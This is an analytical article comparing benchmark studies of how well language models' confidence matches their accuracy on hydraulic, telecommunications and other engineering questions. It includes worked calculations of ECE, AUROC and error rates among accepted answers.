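| How often is an answer right at the model's higher confidence level? | Reliability diagram | 0.80 right at 0.95 | 0.80 right at 0.80 |
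| How far is confidence from accuracy on average? | ECE | 0.16 | 0 |
| Is the confidence more useful than quoting the average accuracy every time? | Brier score, compared with 0.2016 | 0.202 | 0.176 |
| Does the confidence help to decide which answers to check first? | AUROC | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| If the engineer withholds the 20 least confident answers, how many of the rest are wrong? | Error rate at 80 per cent coverage | 20% | 20% |

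An engineer who has to use the model's confidence without correcting it should start with the reliability diagram, looking at the confidence level at which they would skip a check. With a few hundred marked questions from the same kind of work, the engineer can correct the model's confidence levels, so the measures in the last two rows matter more. Recalibration improves neither of these, so a model that ranks its answers poorly needs a different source of confidence, or a person to check more of its work.

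## Hydraulic engineering questions

Hydraulic engineers design dams, levees and hydropower plants, and they rely on physics, calculation and the rules of the country they build in. Researchers at Tsinghua University and other institutions tested language models on all three in Hydro-SE Bench, a set of 4,000 multiple-choice questions in Chinese published in December 2025. They also asked two of the models how confident they were, which most engineering tests don't include.

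### The questions

The team first collected 1,592 questions, some from textbook exercises and some that experts wrote for the purpose. They then cut books, industry standards, laws and statistical yearbooks into short passages and had language models write further questions from each passage, using the experts' questions as examples. Experts reviewed and corrected the results in at least three rounds.

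The questions cover nine subfields, including hydrology, geotechnical engineering, industry standards and power systems, and fall into three types. The first tests basic concepts, such as what defines an ideal fluid. The second tests engineering applications, such as which quality checks apply to the filter layer of an earth-rock dam. The third requires reasoning or calculation. In one example, the model must calculate the depth of runoff for a river basin of 2,916 square kilometres, with six-hourly flows that add up to 11,475 cubic metres per second. Multiplying the total flow by six hours gives the volume of water, and dividing that by the area gives 85 millimetres. Some questions have several right options, and the model has to pick all of them.

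### Accuracy by subject

The team tested 16 models, each set to always pick the most probable token. The ten large commercial models scored between 0.74 and 0.80. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored highest, and GPT-5 scored 0.76. The six smaller open models scored between 0.41 and 0.68. All 16 date from 2025 or earlier, so current models would probably score higher.

The commercial models averaged 0.83 on power systems but only 0.70 on industry standards. They did equally badly on background knowledge, such as the name of China's largest freshwater lake. Size helped much less with standards than with calculation, where the commercial models averaged 0.78 and the small ones 0.50. On standards, the small model GLM-4-32B scored 0.69, better than three of the ten commercial models, including the larger GLM-4.5 from the same company. This is probably because a model can calculate a runoff depth from the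 numbers in the question but has to recall what a standard requires.

### The confidence test

For the confidence test, the team chose the most accurate model from each group, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and GLM-4-32B. They showed each model a question with the answer it had picked and asked it to rate its confidence as a whole number from 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest).

GLM-4-32B rated its confidence 5 on 81.4 per cent of the 4,000 questions, and 74.4 per cent of those answers were right. Of the answers it rated 4, only 34.8 per cent were right. Its overall accuracy was 67.9 per cent.

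| GLM-4-32B's score | Answers | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,256 | 2,422 | 834 | 74.4% |
| 4 or lower | 744 | 294 | 450 | 39.5% |
| All | 4,000 | 2,716 | 1,284 | 67.9% |

The share of GLM's errors that carried the top score is therefore

$$\frac{0.814 \times (1-0.744)}{1-0.679} = \frac{0.208}{0.321} \approx 0.65,$$

or roughly two thirds.

An engineer who accepts every answer with a confidence score of 5 and checks the rest would check 744 answers and find 450 errors, nearly twice the 239 expected in a random selection of the same size. The scores therefore help identify errors, but about one in four of the accepted answers is still wrong, 834 in all. *Towards an automated AI-based framework for floor plan compliance checks* (2026) proposes a similar rule for building regulations, in which software processes high-confidence cases automatically and sends the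 others to a human reviewer. With scores like GLM's, the reviewer would not see most of the errors.

The counts also give GLM an AUROC of about 0.62, which the order of the scores below 5 could change by at most 0.02 in either direction. That order seems to be poor. Answers scored 4 or lower were right 39.5 per cent of the time, but those scored exactly 4 were right only 34.8 per cent of the time, so answers scored 1 to 3 must, as a group, have been right more often than those scored 4. An engineer should not treat a score of 4 from this model as weak evidence that the answer is right.

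DeepSeek gave a 5 less often, on 71.2 per cent of the questions. Its accuracy rose with each step from 3 to 5, and the team found only slight overconfidence in that range. Its average score was 4.64 for right answers and 4.15 for wrong ones, so its wrong answers usually looked confident too. But the average doesn't show how many wrong answers had a 5. It would be 4.15 if 15 per cent of them had a 5 and the rest a 4, or if 79 per cent had a 5 and the rest a 1.

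A user who can choose between models would get fewer errors by using DeepSeek than by filtering GLM's answers by confidence score. DeepSeek made about 816 errors on the whole set, fewer than GLM made among the answers it scored 5. Accepting every DeepSeek answer gives an error rate of 20 per cent, while accepting only the GLM answers scored 5 gives 26 per cent and leaves a fifth of the questions unanswered.

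### What the five-point scale can show

The team compared both models with a line of perfect calibration. But the prompt defined only 5 as the highest confidence and 1 as the lowest, without specifying what share of right answers each score stood for. As with other 1-to-5 scores, how well calibrated the models appear depends partly on the rule for converting scores into percentages.

Both rules in the previous section convert the top score, 5, to 100 per cent, so any error at that score counts as overconfidence. GLM may have used 5 to mean "probably right", which would be a fair description of answers that are right three times in four. The errors are just as serious for someone who skips a check because of a 5, but a single instruction defining the scores might have changed the result.

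The team found DeepSeek underconfident at low scores, meaning that its answers there were right more often than the line predicted. Some of this apparent underconfidence could come from how the scores are converted to percentages. A model that guesses at random among four options will be right about a quarter of the time, but if it reports a 1, either rule converts that to at most 20 per cent, so the model looks underconfident.

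The team also tested both models with only one prompt, which asked for an expert assessment of "the given answer" without mentioning that the model had produced that answer. This may matter because *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models give higher confidence when a prompt presents an answer as their own. An engineer who asks "how sure are you?" during a conversation could therefore get higher confidence scores than the team did.

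The team attributes DeepSeek's better calibration partly to its size. Comparing only two models can't establish that, because they also differ in developer, age and training. In some support of the team's explanation, ffrench-Constant and colleagues found in a general test of 15 newer models that calibration generally improved with model size and reasoning effort. But they also found that newer models were not always better calibrated, so an engineer can't assume that this year's model is well calibrated on hydraulics questions.

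Testing the accuracy of more models would require only about 1,200 of the 4,000 questions. The team drew random subsets of different sizes and found that accuracy varied little once a subset held at least 30 per cent of each question type in each subfield. Checking confidence at rarely used scores would require more questions, because few answers receive those scores.

### Confidence on codes and standards

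The published results, including the appendix, break down accuracy by subfield but not confidence. This gap is important for DeepSeek, which was right on 71 per cent of the questions about industry standards and 85 per cent of those about power systems. The overall results don't show whether its confidence scores were also lower on the standards questions. If they were, an engineer could rely on the scores in both subfields. If they were equally high in both, a score of 5 would be much less reliable on a question about standards.

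*Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering* (2025) asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 and found significantly poorer calibration on knowledge tied to a particular language than on general knowledge. The test did not cover national engineering standards, but these are plausibly closer to language-specific knowledge, which gives some reason to expect poorer calibration on questions about them.

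Standards also change, so a rule on how often to sample a dam's filter layer is correct only for a particular edition, whereas the answer to the runoff calculation will always be 85 millimetres. If a standards body revises the sampling rule after a model's training ends, the model's answer becomes wrong but its confidence stays the same, because the model has not changed. Even a model trained after the revision could give the old rule with high confidence, because its training data may contain many more documents with the old rule than with the new one. Recalibration on older questions would not help, since the old rule was the right answer to them.

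A useful breakdown would therefore separate clauses that have changed recently from those that have not, and record which edition each answer comes from. Until someone publishes one, an engineer has little reason to trust a high confidence score on a question about a standard, and should look up the current edition.

### Later tests in civil and structural engineering

Later tests use newer models and more realistic tasks, but they mostly measure accuracy. *Hammer* (Yu, Shan and colleagues, 2026), a conference abstract also from Tsinghua's hydraulic engineering department, reports that training a model on the field's textbooks, papers, laws and standards raised its score from 68.8 to 84.9 per cent, but gives no figures for the model's confidence. *A Large Language Model-Empowered Agent for Reliable and Robust Structural Analysis* (2025) measures how often models get beam problems right over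 repeated runs, and agreement between those runs could serve as a measure of confidence.

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Fire Safety Code Interpretation*, wrote 400 multiple-choice and 100 open questions on Hong Kong's fire safety code. When the multiple-choice prompt no longer named Hong Kong, Grok-4's score fell from 90 to 84 per cent and Claude Opus 4.5's from 86 to 81. Accuracy fell in 12 of the 14 model configurations. A well-calibrated model would lower its confidence when the question leaves out the jurisdiction, but the researchers did not ask the models for their confidence.

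On the open questions, registered architects and fire engineers gave five of the models average accuracy scores of roughly 57 to 65 out of 100. These scores are not percentages of right answers, because answers could earn partial credit. An answer that cited a real but irrelevant clause got 80 points, and one with invented content got 30. A calibration test would need a pass mark to separate right answers from wrong ones, and experts would not always agree on which answers had passed. Qiu and colleagues dropped 32 of the 100 open questions because the raters disagreed too much.

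The closest later test of a model's judgement about its own work comes from structural design. In *Vibe Building*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a language model proposes changes to a building's design and a physics engine calculates whether the result meets the code for wind and earthquakes. The system revises the design until it passes or the attempts run out. For comparison, they had the language model decide when a design passed, giving it the brief, the code limits and the design's dimensions, but not the calculated loads and movements.

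The language model accepted a design in 49 per cent of attempts, but only 21 per cent of attempts produced an accepted design that met the code. So 58 per cent of the designs it accepted broke the code. With a stronger model as the judge, the share was still 57 per cent. When the physics engine decided which designs to accept, 78 per cent of attempts ended in an accepted design, and all of those designs met the limits the engine calculated.

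The judge gave only pass or fail verdicts, so these figures can't show whether a stated confidence of 80 per cent would have matched the model's accuracy. The set-up also favours false passes, because a design that the judge rejects goes back for revision and another verdict, which gives the judge several chances to pass a flawed design. An engineer who keeps asking a model to fix its work until it approves the result runs much the same risk.

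The newest models still struggle with complete engineering jobs. In *PLE*, Han, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) gave models 85 tasks of the kind a client would pay for, each with a folder of drawings, reports and spreadsheets that could include outdated revisions. The best overall combination of model and software, Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, averaged 69.9 per cent on the 18 civil engineering tasks and 46.6 per cent on the 10 structural ones. These averages include partial credit, and the study does not report the models' confidence.

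A confidence figure for a design has to specify what it covers. In the half of the tasks that Han and colleagues built with the help of AI agents, the items that Claude Opus 5.5 delivered met 91 per cent of their requirements on average, but only 41 per cent of the items met every requirement for safety and feasibility. Confidence of 91 per cent would be about right for the claim that a requirement picked at random is met, but far too high for the claim that a whole item is safe to build.

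## Telecommunications standards questions

In April 2026, Saenko and colleagues at North Carolina State University tried to measure and improve models' confidence on telecommunications questions, whereas the hydraulic engineering study only measured it. They wanted to know when a network engineer can act on a model's answer without checking it, for example by sending a new configuration to a live network. They used three sets of multiple-choice questions to test Google's open Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, which are small compared with the best current models.

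### The three question sets

Maatouk, Ayed and colleagues (2023) built TeleQnA, the largest set, with 10,000 questions. They gave GPT-3.5 passages from telecommunications documents and had it write multiple-choice questions. A second copy of GPT-3.5 answered each question from the same passage without seeing the intended answer, and they kept the question only if the two answers matched. Experts then reviewed the remaining questions in two rounds.

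Only 3,000 of the questions come from material on standards: 2,000 from detailed specifications and 1,000 from overviews. Of the rest, 6,500 come from research literature and 500 test vocabulary. One specification question is about the size of a certain memory buffer in a phone under Release 17 of the standards from 3GPP, the body that writes them for mobile networks. The answer is 45 kilobytes, and a later revision can't make it wrong because the question includes the release number. In 2023 GPT-4 answered 87 per cent of the vocabulary questions correctly but only 65 per cent of those on specifications. An average over the whole set is therefore a poor measure of performance on specifications, and Saenko and colleagues don't break down their confidence results by category.

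The second set, ORANBench, covers open radio access networks (O-RAN), a design that lets operators combine equipment from different makers. Gajjar and Shah (2024), in *ORAN-Bench-13K*, used Google's Gemini 1.5 to write 13,952 questions from 116 O-RAN specifications, answer them as a check, and sort them by difficulty. They describe no expert review. Gajjar and Shah (2025), in *ORANSight-2.0*, then made ORANBench by drawing 500 of these questions from each of the three difficulty levels. One easy question asks which component controls the radio network in near real time. The correct option is "Near-RT RIC", where RT stands for real time.

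The same 2025 paper introduced srsRANBench, a set of 1,502 questions about the C++ code of srsRAN, an open-source 5G system. Many of them ask what a function does, which the function's name can reveal. For example, `create_ccch_message` generates a CCCH message. This may be why the smallest Gemma model got 85 per cent of these questions right but only 69 per cent in each of the other two sets.

Some of the errors in such tests come from ambiguous questions. Maatouk and colleagues deliberately kept some TeleQnA questions with more than one defensible option. One is about the energy advantages of a data centre on a high-altitude platform. The marked answer is that it saves cooling energy and harvests solar energy, but they accept that using renewable energy, another option, is also an advantage. A model that chooses that option with full confidence counts as overconfident. Nobody knows how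 many questions are like this, so ambiguous questions may account for part of the overconfidence measured on TeleQnA.

Saenko and colleagues took all three sets from a collection run by the GSMA, which represents mobile operators. They tested the 12-billion-parameter model on about 13,000 questions and the other two models on a sample of 1,300. The GSMA now lists only 200 questions for ORANBench and 300 for srsRANBench, so scores on its public leaderboard may not be comparable with the ones below.

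### Asking for the answer and the confidence together

In the first test, a single prompt asked the model to reason through the question, choose an option, assign the question to a category and rate its confidence from 1 (unknown) to 5 (certain). It is fairer to treat a wrong answer scored 5 as overconfident here than in the hydraulics test, where the prompt described 5 only as the "highest" confidence.

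The smallest model rated essentially all its answers 4 or 5. Saenko and colleagues suggest that a model which has just argued for an answer continues to justify it when scoring it. A score produced this way barely helps an engineer choose which answers to check.

### Reviewing the reasoning several times

Their remedy separates the answer from the judgement of it. It has four steps:

1. The model answers the question and writes out its reasoning.
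2. A new prompt shows the same model the question, the answer and the reasoning, and tells it to act as a quality checker. The model lists one or two technical assumptions in the reasoning, judges whether they lead logically to the answer, and gives a score from 1 to 5. It doesn't see the correct answer.
3. The software repeats the review several times, and the scores can differ between runs.
4. The average of the scores becomes the confidence:

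$$E = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i,$$

where $s_i$ is the score from review $i$ and $N$ is the number of reviews. Scores of 1, 2 and 2, for example, give an average of 1.67.

Saenko and colleagues don't state $N$, but the averages they quote, such as 1.66 and 4.25, suggest three or four reviews per answer. Counting the answer itself, the model would then run four or five times per question. Unlike methods that measure agreement across sampled answers, this one generates a single answer and repeats only the review.

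The method needs no training and no access to token probabilities, so an engineer could use it with any commercial model. The average also allows finer distinctions than a choice between 4 and 5. When a TeleQnA question asked what CSAT stands for, the model invented "Coexistence Support for Access Technologies" and rated its answer 5, but the reviews averaged 1.66. Another question asked how many bits a 5G component modulates. The model repeatedly calculated 32, found no such option and picked 512 as the closest reasonable value. It rated that answer 3, and the reviews lowered the score to 2.

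The CSAT example also shows that the review can give an incorrect answer a low score for a mistaken reason. CSAT stands for carrier sensing adaptive transmission, a technique that helps LTE networks share unlicensed spectrum with Wi-Fi. The review rejected the model's answer on the grounds that CSAT means customer satisfaction and that no cellular technology has that abbreviation. The same error could have led it to reject the correct expansion.

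Averaging removes random differences between reviews, but it can't correct an error that appears in all of them. The review prompt also has the model check whether the assumptions lead to the answer, not whether they are true. If the model misremembers a clause in a standard and reasons correctly from the mistaken version, it may approve the result in every review.

### ECE before and after the reviews

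The reviews reduced ECE, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, for every model on every question set. The table shows the published figures, with each model's error rate added.

| Question set | Gemma 3 model | Questions | Error rate | ECE, single prompt | ECE, repeated reviews | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeleQnA | 4B | 1,000 | 0.315 | 0.400 | 0.108 | 73% |
| TeleQnA | 12B | 10,000 | 0.315 | 0.314 | 0.244 | 22% |
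| TeleQnA | 27B | 1,000 | 0.257 | 0.255 | 0.172 | 33% |
| ORANBench | 4B | 150 | 0.307 | 0.800 | 0.093 | 88% |
| ORANBench | 12B | 1,500 | 0.323 | 0.318 | 0.249 | 22% |
| ORANBench | 27B | 150 | 0.253 | 0.252 | 0.208 | 17% |
| srsRANBench | 4B | 150 | 0.147 | 0.147 | 0.108 | 27% |
| srsRANBench | 12B | 1,502 | 0.196 | 0.191 | 0.107 | 44% |
| srsRANBench | 27B | 150 | 0.247 | 0.243 | 0.168 | 31% |

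If a model gives every answer a confidence of 1, its ECE equals its error rate. In seven of the nine rows, the first ECE is within 0.005 of the error rate. If all the scores in those rows were 4 or 5, about 97 per cent or more of them must have been 5, so the scores barely distinguished one answer from another.

The other two rows are for the smallest model and show the largest reductions. Saenko and colleagues feature the 88 per cent reduction in their abstract, but it starts from the ECE of 0.800. As noted earlier, scores of 4 and 5 can't produce that value under either of the usual conversions.

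The limit of about 0.48 comes from the worst case, in which every right answer gets a 4, or a confidence of 0.75 under the lower of the two conversions, and every wrong answer gets a 5:

$$0.693 \times |1-0.75| + 0.307 \times |0-1| \approx 0.48.$$

Converting the scores to confidences differently wouldn't explain the 0.800 either. If the scores were no higher for right answers than for wrong ones, about 69 per cent of the answers were right at each score, so a confidence between 0 and 1 could differ from the accuracy by at most 0.69.

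The 0.400 figure for TeleQnA is possible but unlikely. The model would have had to give a score of 4 to at least a third of its answers, get more than nine in ten of those right, and give most of its wrong answers a 5. That pattern would contradict the finding that the scores barely separated right answers from wrong ones.

If the smallest model's stated confidence was close to 100 per cent on these two sets, as it apparently was on srsRANBench, its initial ECE would have been about 0.31 on each. The reviews would then have reduced it by 66 per cent on TeleQnA and 70 per cent on ORANBench. Those would still be the largest improvements in the table, so the method did change the smallest model's scores considerably. However, the 88 per cent figure shouldn't be quoted.

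Saenko and colleagues also tried the median of the review scores and report that the mean did better in 55 per cent of conditions. The mean had the lower expected calibration error (ECE) in four of the nine comparisons, the median had the lower error in four, and they tied in one, so an engineer could use either.

### The "auto-accept" tier

Saenko and colleagues propose four tiers based on these results. In two of the tiers, the question goes to a retrieval system, which searches the specifications for relevant passages and gives them to the model for another attempt.

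| Average review score | Proposed action | 12B: share right | 27B: share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 to 5 | Accept automatically | 73% | 78% |
| 4 to 4.5 | Consider retrieval | 65% | 71% |
| 3 to 4 | Use retrieval | 59% | 66% |
| Below 3 | Discard or flag | 44% or less | 60% or less |
| All answers | | 70% | 74% |

The last row is the average accuracy over the three sets, weighted by the number of questions. Accuracy falls with each tier, so the reviews carry some information. For the 12-billion-parameter model, more than half of the answers scored below 3 were wrong, so they are worth checking. For the larger model, up to 60 per cent of such answers were right, so discarding them would lose many correct ones.

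In the top tier, which Saenko and colleagues call "a reliable auto-accept criterion", 27 per cent of the accepted answers were wrong for the 12-billion-parameter model and 22 per cent for the larger one. Accepting every answer without review would have given error rates of 30 and 26 per cent, so the extra runs of the model prevent only three or four errors in every hundred accepted answers.

The top tier also contains a large share of the errors. Saenko and colleagues don't report how many answers fell into each tier, but the accuracies imply a minimum for the top one. The 12-billion-parameter model was right 70 per cent of the time overall but no more than 65 per cent of the time in any lower tier, so more than half of its answers must have been in the top tier. Those answers contained at least about half of its errors.

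The smallest model had the largest fall in ECE, but it never averaged 4.5 or higher when it reviewed its own answers, so none reached the top tier, which the scheme would accept automatically. When it reviewed the 12-billion-parameter model's answers, about 73 per cent of those it placed in the top tier were right, the same as when the larger model reviewed itself. A small model can apparently do the reviewing with less computation and the same proportion of errors among the accepted answers.

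Using a better model would help about as much as the filter. Without filtering, 74 per cent of the 27-billion-parameter model's answers were correct, slightly more than the 73 per cent in the smaller model's top tier. The comparison is rough because the two models answered different numbers of questions, but the hydraulic results showed a similar pattern.

### Why ECE fell so much

ECE can fall just because a model's confidence scores are lower on average. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 70 right and gives every answer a confidence of 1. The table compares these scores with two invented alternatives.

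| Confidence | ECE | AUROC | Expected errors in the 50 most confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 for every answer | 0.30 | 0.50 | 15 |
| 0.70 for every answer | 0 | 0.50 | 15 |
| 0.80 for 50 answers (37 right) and 0.70 for 50 (33 right) | 0.05 | 0.55 | 13 |

The second row is the same case as Model A earlier. In the third row, ECE is 83 per cent lower than in the first, but an engineer who accepts the 50 most confident answers avoids only two errors. Anyone with a few hundred marked questions could get the result in the second row by replacing every 5 with the model's average accuracy. Saenko and colleagues didn't compare their method with this much simpler correction.

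They don't report AUROC either, but their tiers allow a rough estimate of how well the top one separates right answers from wrong ones. Let $p$ be the share of answers in the top tier, $a$ the accuracy in that tier and $A$ the overall accuracy. With only two groups, the top tier and everything else, AUROC is again the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong ones withheld:

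$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2}+\frac{p\,(a-A)}{2A(1-A)}.$$

The share $p$ is unknown but can't exceed 1, so AUROC for this split is at most about 0.58 for the 12-billion-parameter model and 0.59 for the larger one. The full AUROC could be somewhat higher, depending on the order of scores within the two groups. For comparison, GLM-4-32B reached about 0.62 on the hydraulic questions with a single score for each answer.

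Saenko and colleagues also set the tiers using the same questions they used to measure each tier's accuracy. An engineer who wants to use the 4.5 threshold should first test it on new questions from their own work.

### Setting a threshold from known answers

Hou, Park and colleagues (2025) tested another approach on TeleQnA in *Reliable LLM-Based Edge-Cloud-Expert Cascades for Telecom Knowledge Systems*. A small model, Qwen2-1.5B, answers a question if its confidence is high enough and varies little between different versions of the model or the prompt. Otherwise the question goes to the larger Qwen2-7B or to a human expert. The researchers assume the expert is always right. The method uses 100 questions with known answers to set the thresholds, and keeps the system's error rate below a chosen limit with 95 per cent probability.

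The guarantee doesn't depend on good confidence scores, but it requires a wide safety margin. If $N$ is the number of known answers, $\alpha$ the limit and $r$ the error rate on the known answers, a threshold passes only if

$$e^{-2N(\alpha-r)^2}\le 0.01$$

and $r$ is below $\alpha$. The 0.01 is the permitted 5 per cent risk divided among the five settings they try for how much the confidence may vary. With a limit of 30 per cent and 100 known answers, the observed error rate has to be about 15 per cent or lower. A limit of 10 per cent can't pass at all with so few answers, even if none is wrong, and the method then sends every question to an expert. A limit of 5 per cent would take more than 900 known answers.

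Hou and colleagues found that their method kept error rates within the set limits, while simply choosing the thresholds that performed best on the known answers often did not. With only 10 known answers and a limit of 30 per cent, the simpler approach had an error rate of about 40 per cent. But when the limit was below the larger model's own error rate of about 30 per cent, their method sent most questions to experts. Better confidence scores would reduce the experts' workload. Scores based on token probability led to fewer errors than stated confidence averaged over ten prompts.

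The error limit covers the whole system, including the questions that experts answer. If experts answer half the questions and make no errors, an overall error rate of 15 per cent means that 30 per cent of the models' answers are wrong. An engineer who acts on the models' answers needs an error limit for those answers alone.

### Newer models

Newer models get more of these questions right. In *TelecomGPT-R1*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained an open 9-billion-parameter model on telecommunications material. In August 2026 it scored 84.3 per cent on TeleQnA, 86.7 on ORANBench and 88.7 on srsRANBench. It averaged 82.1 per cent over seven telecommunications test sets, compared with 75.6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 73.3 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 71.9 for GPT-5. A September follow-up, also titled *TelecomGPT-R1*, describes a 27-billion-parameter version that averages 89.6 per cent.

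Higher accuracy would reduce ECE even if the confidence scores remained useless. If the 9-billion-parameter model gave every answer a confidence of 100%, its ECE on TeleQnA would be 0.157, lower than the largest Gemma model's 0.172 with repeated reviews. An engineer comparing a new model with an old one therefore needs AUROC, or the error rate among accepted answers, as well as ECE.

Nobody seems to have published confidence tests of the leading commercial models on these three sets. Wang and colleagues measure accuracy, and they trained the August model with reinforcement learning that rewarded right answers regardless of confidence. A useful test would need many questions, because a model that is right 84 per cent of the time makes only about 24 errors on 150 questions. The full TeleQnA set would yield about 1,600 errors, enough to examine the specification questions separately.

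Newer models can still give convincing explanations for wrong answers. Wang and colleagues describe how GPT-5.5 misdiagnosed a drop in a phone's download speed. It based its diagnosis on the phone having switched cells around the time of the drop, without checking the antenna's tilt, which was part of the evidence for the correct diagnosis. A reviewer that sees only this explanation could approve it every time. It would be more likely to find the error if it also had the antenna data and the diagnostic rules.

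For questions about standards, the equivalent is to give the model the relevant clauses. In 2023, Maatouk and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 passages from the standards, and its accuracy on specification questions rose from 57 to about 70 per cent, a relative gain of 22.5 per cent. This gain was larger than the top review tier achieved for either Gemma model. The engineer can also read the same passages to check the answer.

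## Engineering questions compared with other subjects

The hydraulic and telecommunications results don't show whether models' confidence matches their accuracy less well in engineering than in other subjects, because neither study tested the same models on unrelated subjects. Later researchers have made that comparison with general test sets, and their results seem to conflict. In one study, engineering had the worst calibration of nine subjects. In another, models' accuracy fell sharply as questions became more specialised, but their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones did not.

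### Engineering in MMLU and MMLU-Pro

Most of these comparisons use MMLU or its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. Only one of MMLU's 57 subjects, electrical engineering, is a branch of engineering. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) puts it in a separate engineering category, while *Reasoning or Retrieval?* (2025) groups it with physics, chemistry and astronomy. An MMLU result for "engineering" therefore covers only electrical engineering, and a result for "science" may include it.

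MMLU-Pro covers engineering better than MMLU does. *Reinforcement Inference* (2026) reports that it has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, including 969 in its engineering category. Questions have up to ten options, compared with four in MMLU, so a guess is more likely to be wrong. A model that guesses at random and states 90 per cent confidence is overconfident by 65 percentage points with four options and by 80 with ten.

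Engineering was also one of the hardest subjects for 2024 models. *Reinforcement Inference* reprints reference scores in which Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 48.7 per cent of the engineering questions correctly, compared with 70.4 per cent in physics and 72.8 per cent in mathematics.

Both sets consist of exam-style questions on textbook engineering, so they share the limits of multiple-choice tests described earlier.

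### GPT-4o mini on nine subjects

The most direct comparison is in an appendix to Zong and colleagues' paper on when a model should decline to answer. They gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024, 7,870 MMLU-Pro questions from nine subjects, including all 969 engineering questions. They prompted the model to think step by step, then give the letter of its answer and a confidence between 0 and 1. For each of five prompt wordings, they ran every question ten times and took the most frequent answer and the median confidence.

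The prompt's wording made little difference in engineering. ECE for stated confidence was between 0.47 and 0.49 with all five prompts, compared with 0.29 to 0.31 in physics, 0.20 to 0.23 in mathematics and 0.12 to 0.14 in biology. The table averages the five prompts. Its last column shows the calculated ECE if the model had stated 0.90 for every answer.

| Subject | Questions | Error rate | ECE, stated confidence | ECE if confidence were always 0.90 |
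|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 844 | 25% | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Biology | 717 | 19% | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Psychology | 798 | 26% | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Mathematics | 1,351 | 27% | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Computer science | 410 | 32% | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Physics | 1,299 | 37% | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| History | 381 | 43% | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Law | 1,101 | 61% | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Engineering | 969 | 59% | 0.48 | 0.49 |

If a model always states a confidence of 0.90 and is right less often than that, its ECE is its error rate minus 0.10. This formula uses only the model's error rate in each subject, yet it comes within 0.05 of the measured ECE in all nine subjects and is almost exact in engineering. A high error rate and roughly the usual confidence are therefore enough to explain why engineering has the worst result in the table, without any special weakness in judging engineering answers.

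The published figures also limit how much the model's confidence can have varied. ECE is never smaller than the calibration gap, so average confidence can't exceed accuracy plus ECE, which is 0.89 in engineering and 0.94 in mathematics. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, these are its actual averages, and its confidence was only 0.05 lower in engineering although its accuracy was 0.32 lower.

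Law is a useful comparison because the model did about as badly there. By the same calculation, its average confidence in law was about 0.85, slightly lower than in engineering. This difference in confidence might hint at a small additional problem with engineering, but it is far too small to explain the gap between 0.48 and the 0.13 in biology.

Zong and colleagues describe calibration as consistent across subjects, with law and engineering as the main exceptions, and link these to earlier evidence that calibration gets worse in unfamiliar domains. That description is fair, but the model's confidence may have involved little judgement of its own answers in the other subjects, so the result doesn't show that such judgement failed in law and engineering. The prompt may have encouraged similar confidence scores in every subject, because it included worked examples, and the biology example printed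 in the paper ends with a confidence of 0.95.

An engineer using this model should start by ignoring the 90 per cent, largely regardless of its cause. If the model had stated a confidence of 0.41, its accuracy in engineering, for every answer, its Brier score would have been 0.24, where lower is better. Its actual confidence scored 0.46. In biology, stating the average accuracy every time would have scored 0.16, and the model's own confidence was nearly as good at 0.17.

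#### Did token probabilities do better?

Zong and colleagues also recorded the probability of the token for the chosen letter. In engineering, this probability had an ECE of 0.30 to 0.34, clearly lower than that of stated confidence. However, the two measures had almost the same Brier scores, about 0.45 and 0.46, and there is reason to distrust the lower ECE.

As shown earlier, answers that share a confidence $p$ and are right a share $r$ of the time have a Brier score of $(p-r)^2+r(1-r)$. The first term is at most the distance between $p$ and $r$, and the second is at most 0.25. A Brier score therefore can't exceed ECE by more than 0.25, or about 0.30 after allowing for differences in confidence within each of the ten bins. With one wording of the law prompt, the published ECE for token probability is 0.25 and the Brier score is 0.57, a difference of 0.32, so the two figures can't both be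 right for the same answers. The engineering figures are within the limit, but they presumably come from the same calculation, so they are weak evidence that token probabilities are better calibrated on engineering questions.

### Discrimination in 33 models

Zong and colleagues did not report AUROC by subject, so their results don't show whether GPT-4o mini's wrong engineering answers had lower confidence than its right ones. Cacioli (2026), in *Domain-level metacognitive monitoring in frontier LLMs*, made this comparison for 33 models, using different questions. He sorted MMLU's subjects into six groups and drew 250 questions from each. The models, tested in March and April 2026, included Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model gave the letter of its answer and then a confidence from 0 to 100, without being told to reason first.

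In the corrected second version of the paper, applied and professional subjects, such as law, medicine and accounting, had clearly the highest mean AUROC, at 0.750. Natural science had 0.662 and formal reasoning 0.655, and the other three groups fell in between.

Low accuracy doesn't explain this ranking. In the first version's figures, the models answered 83 per cent of the applied questions correctly, the lowest share of the six groups, and 85 per cent of the formal ones. Confidence therefore identified errors best in the group with the lowest accuracy, whereas GPT-4o mini's ECE rose almost in step with its error rate.

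Cacioli hypothesizes that applied questions often depend on a specific piece of knowledge, which a model either has or lacks, while a model can get a formal problem wrong through a series of plausible steps. The study didn't test this. If it is right, engineering would include both kinds of question. Recalling the clearance that a code requires resembles the applied questions, and calculating a beam's deflection resembles the formal ones.

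#### Where electrical engineering falls

The paper gives the size of each group but lists only some of the subjects. Cacioli keeps the full list in a separate code repository. The sizes suggest that electrical engineering is in the formal reasoning group. MMLU's test questions in astronomy, anatomy and the seven biology, chemistry and physics subjects add up to 1,532, exactly the size of the natural science group. The eleven subjects in mathematics, statistics, logic and computing add up to 1,765, and adding the 145 electrical engineering questions gives 1,910, exactly the size of the formal reasoning group.

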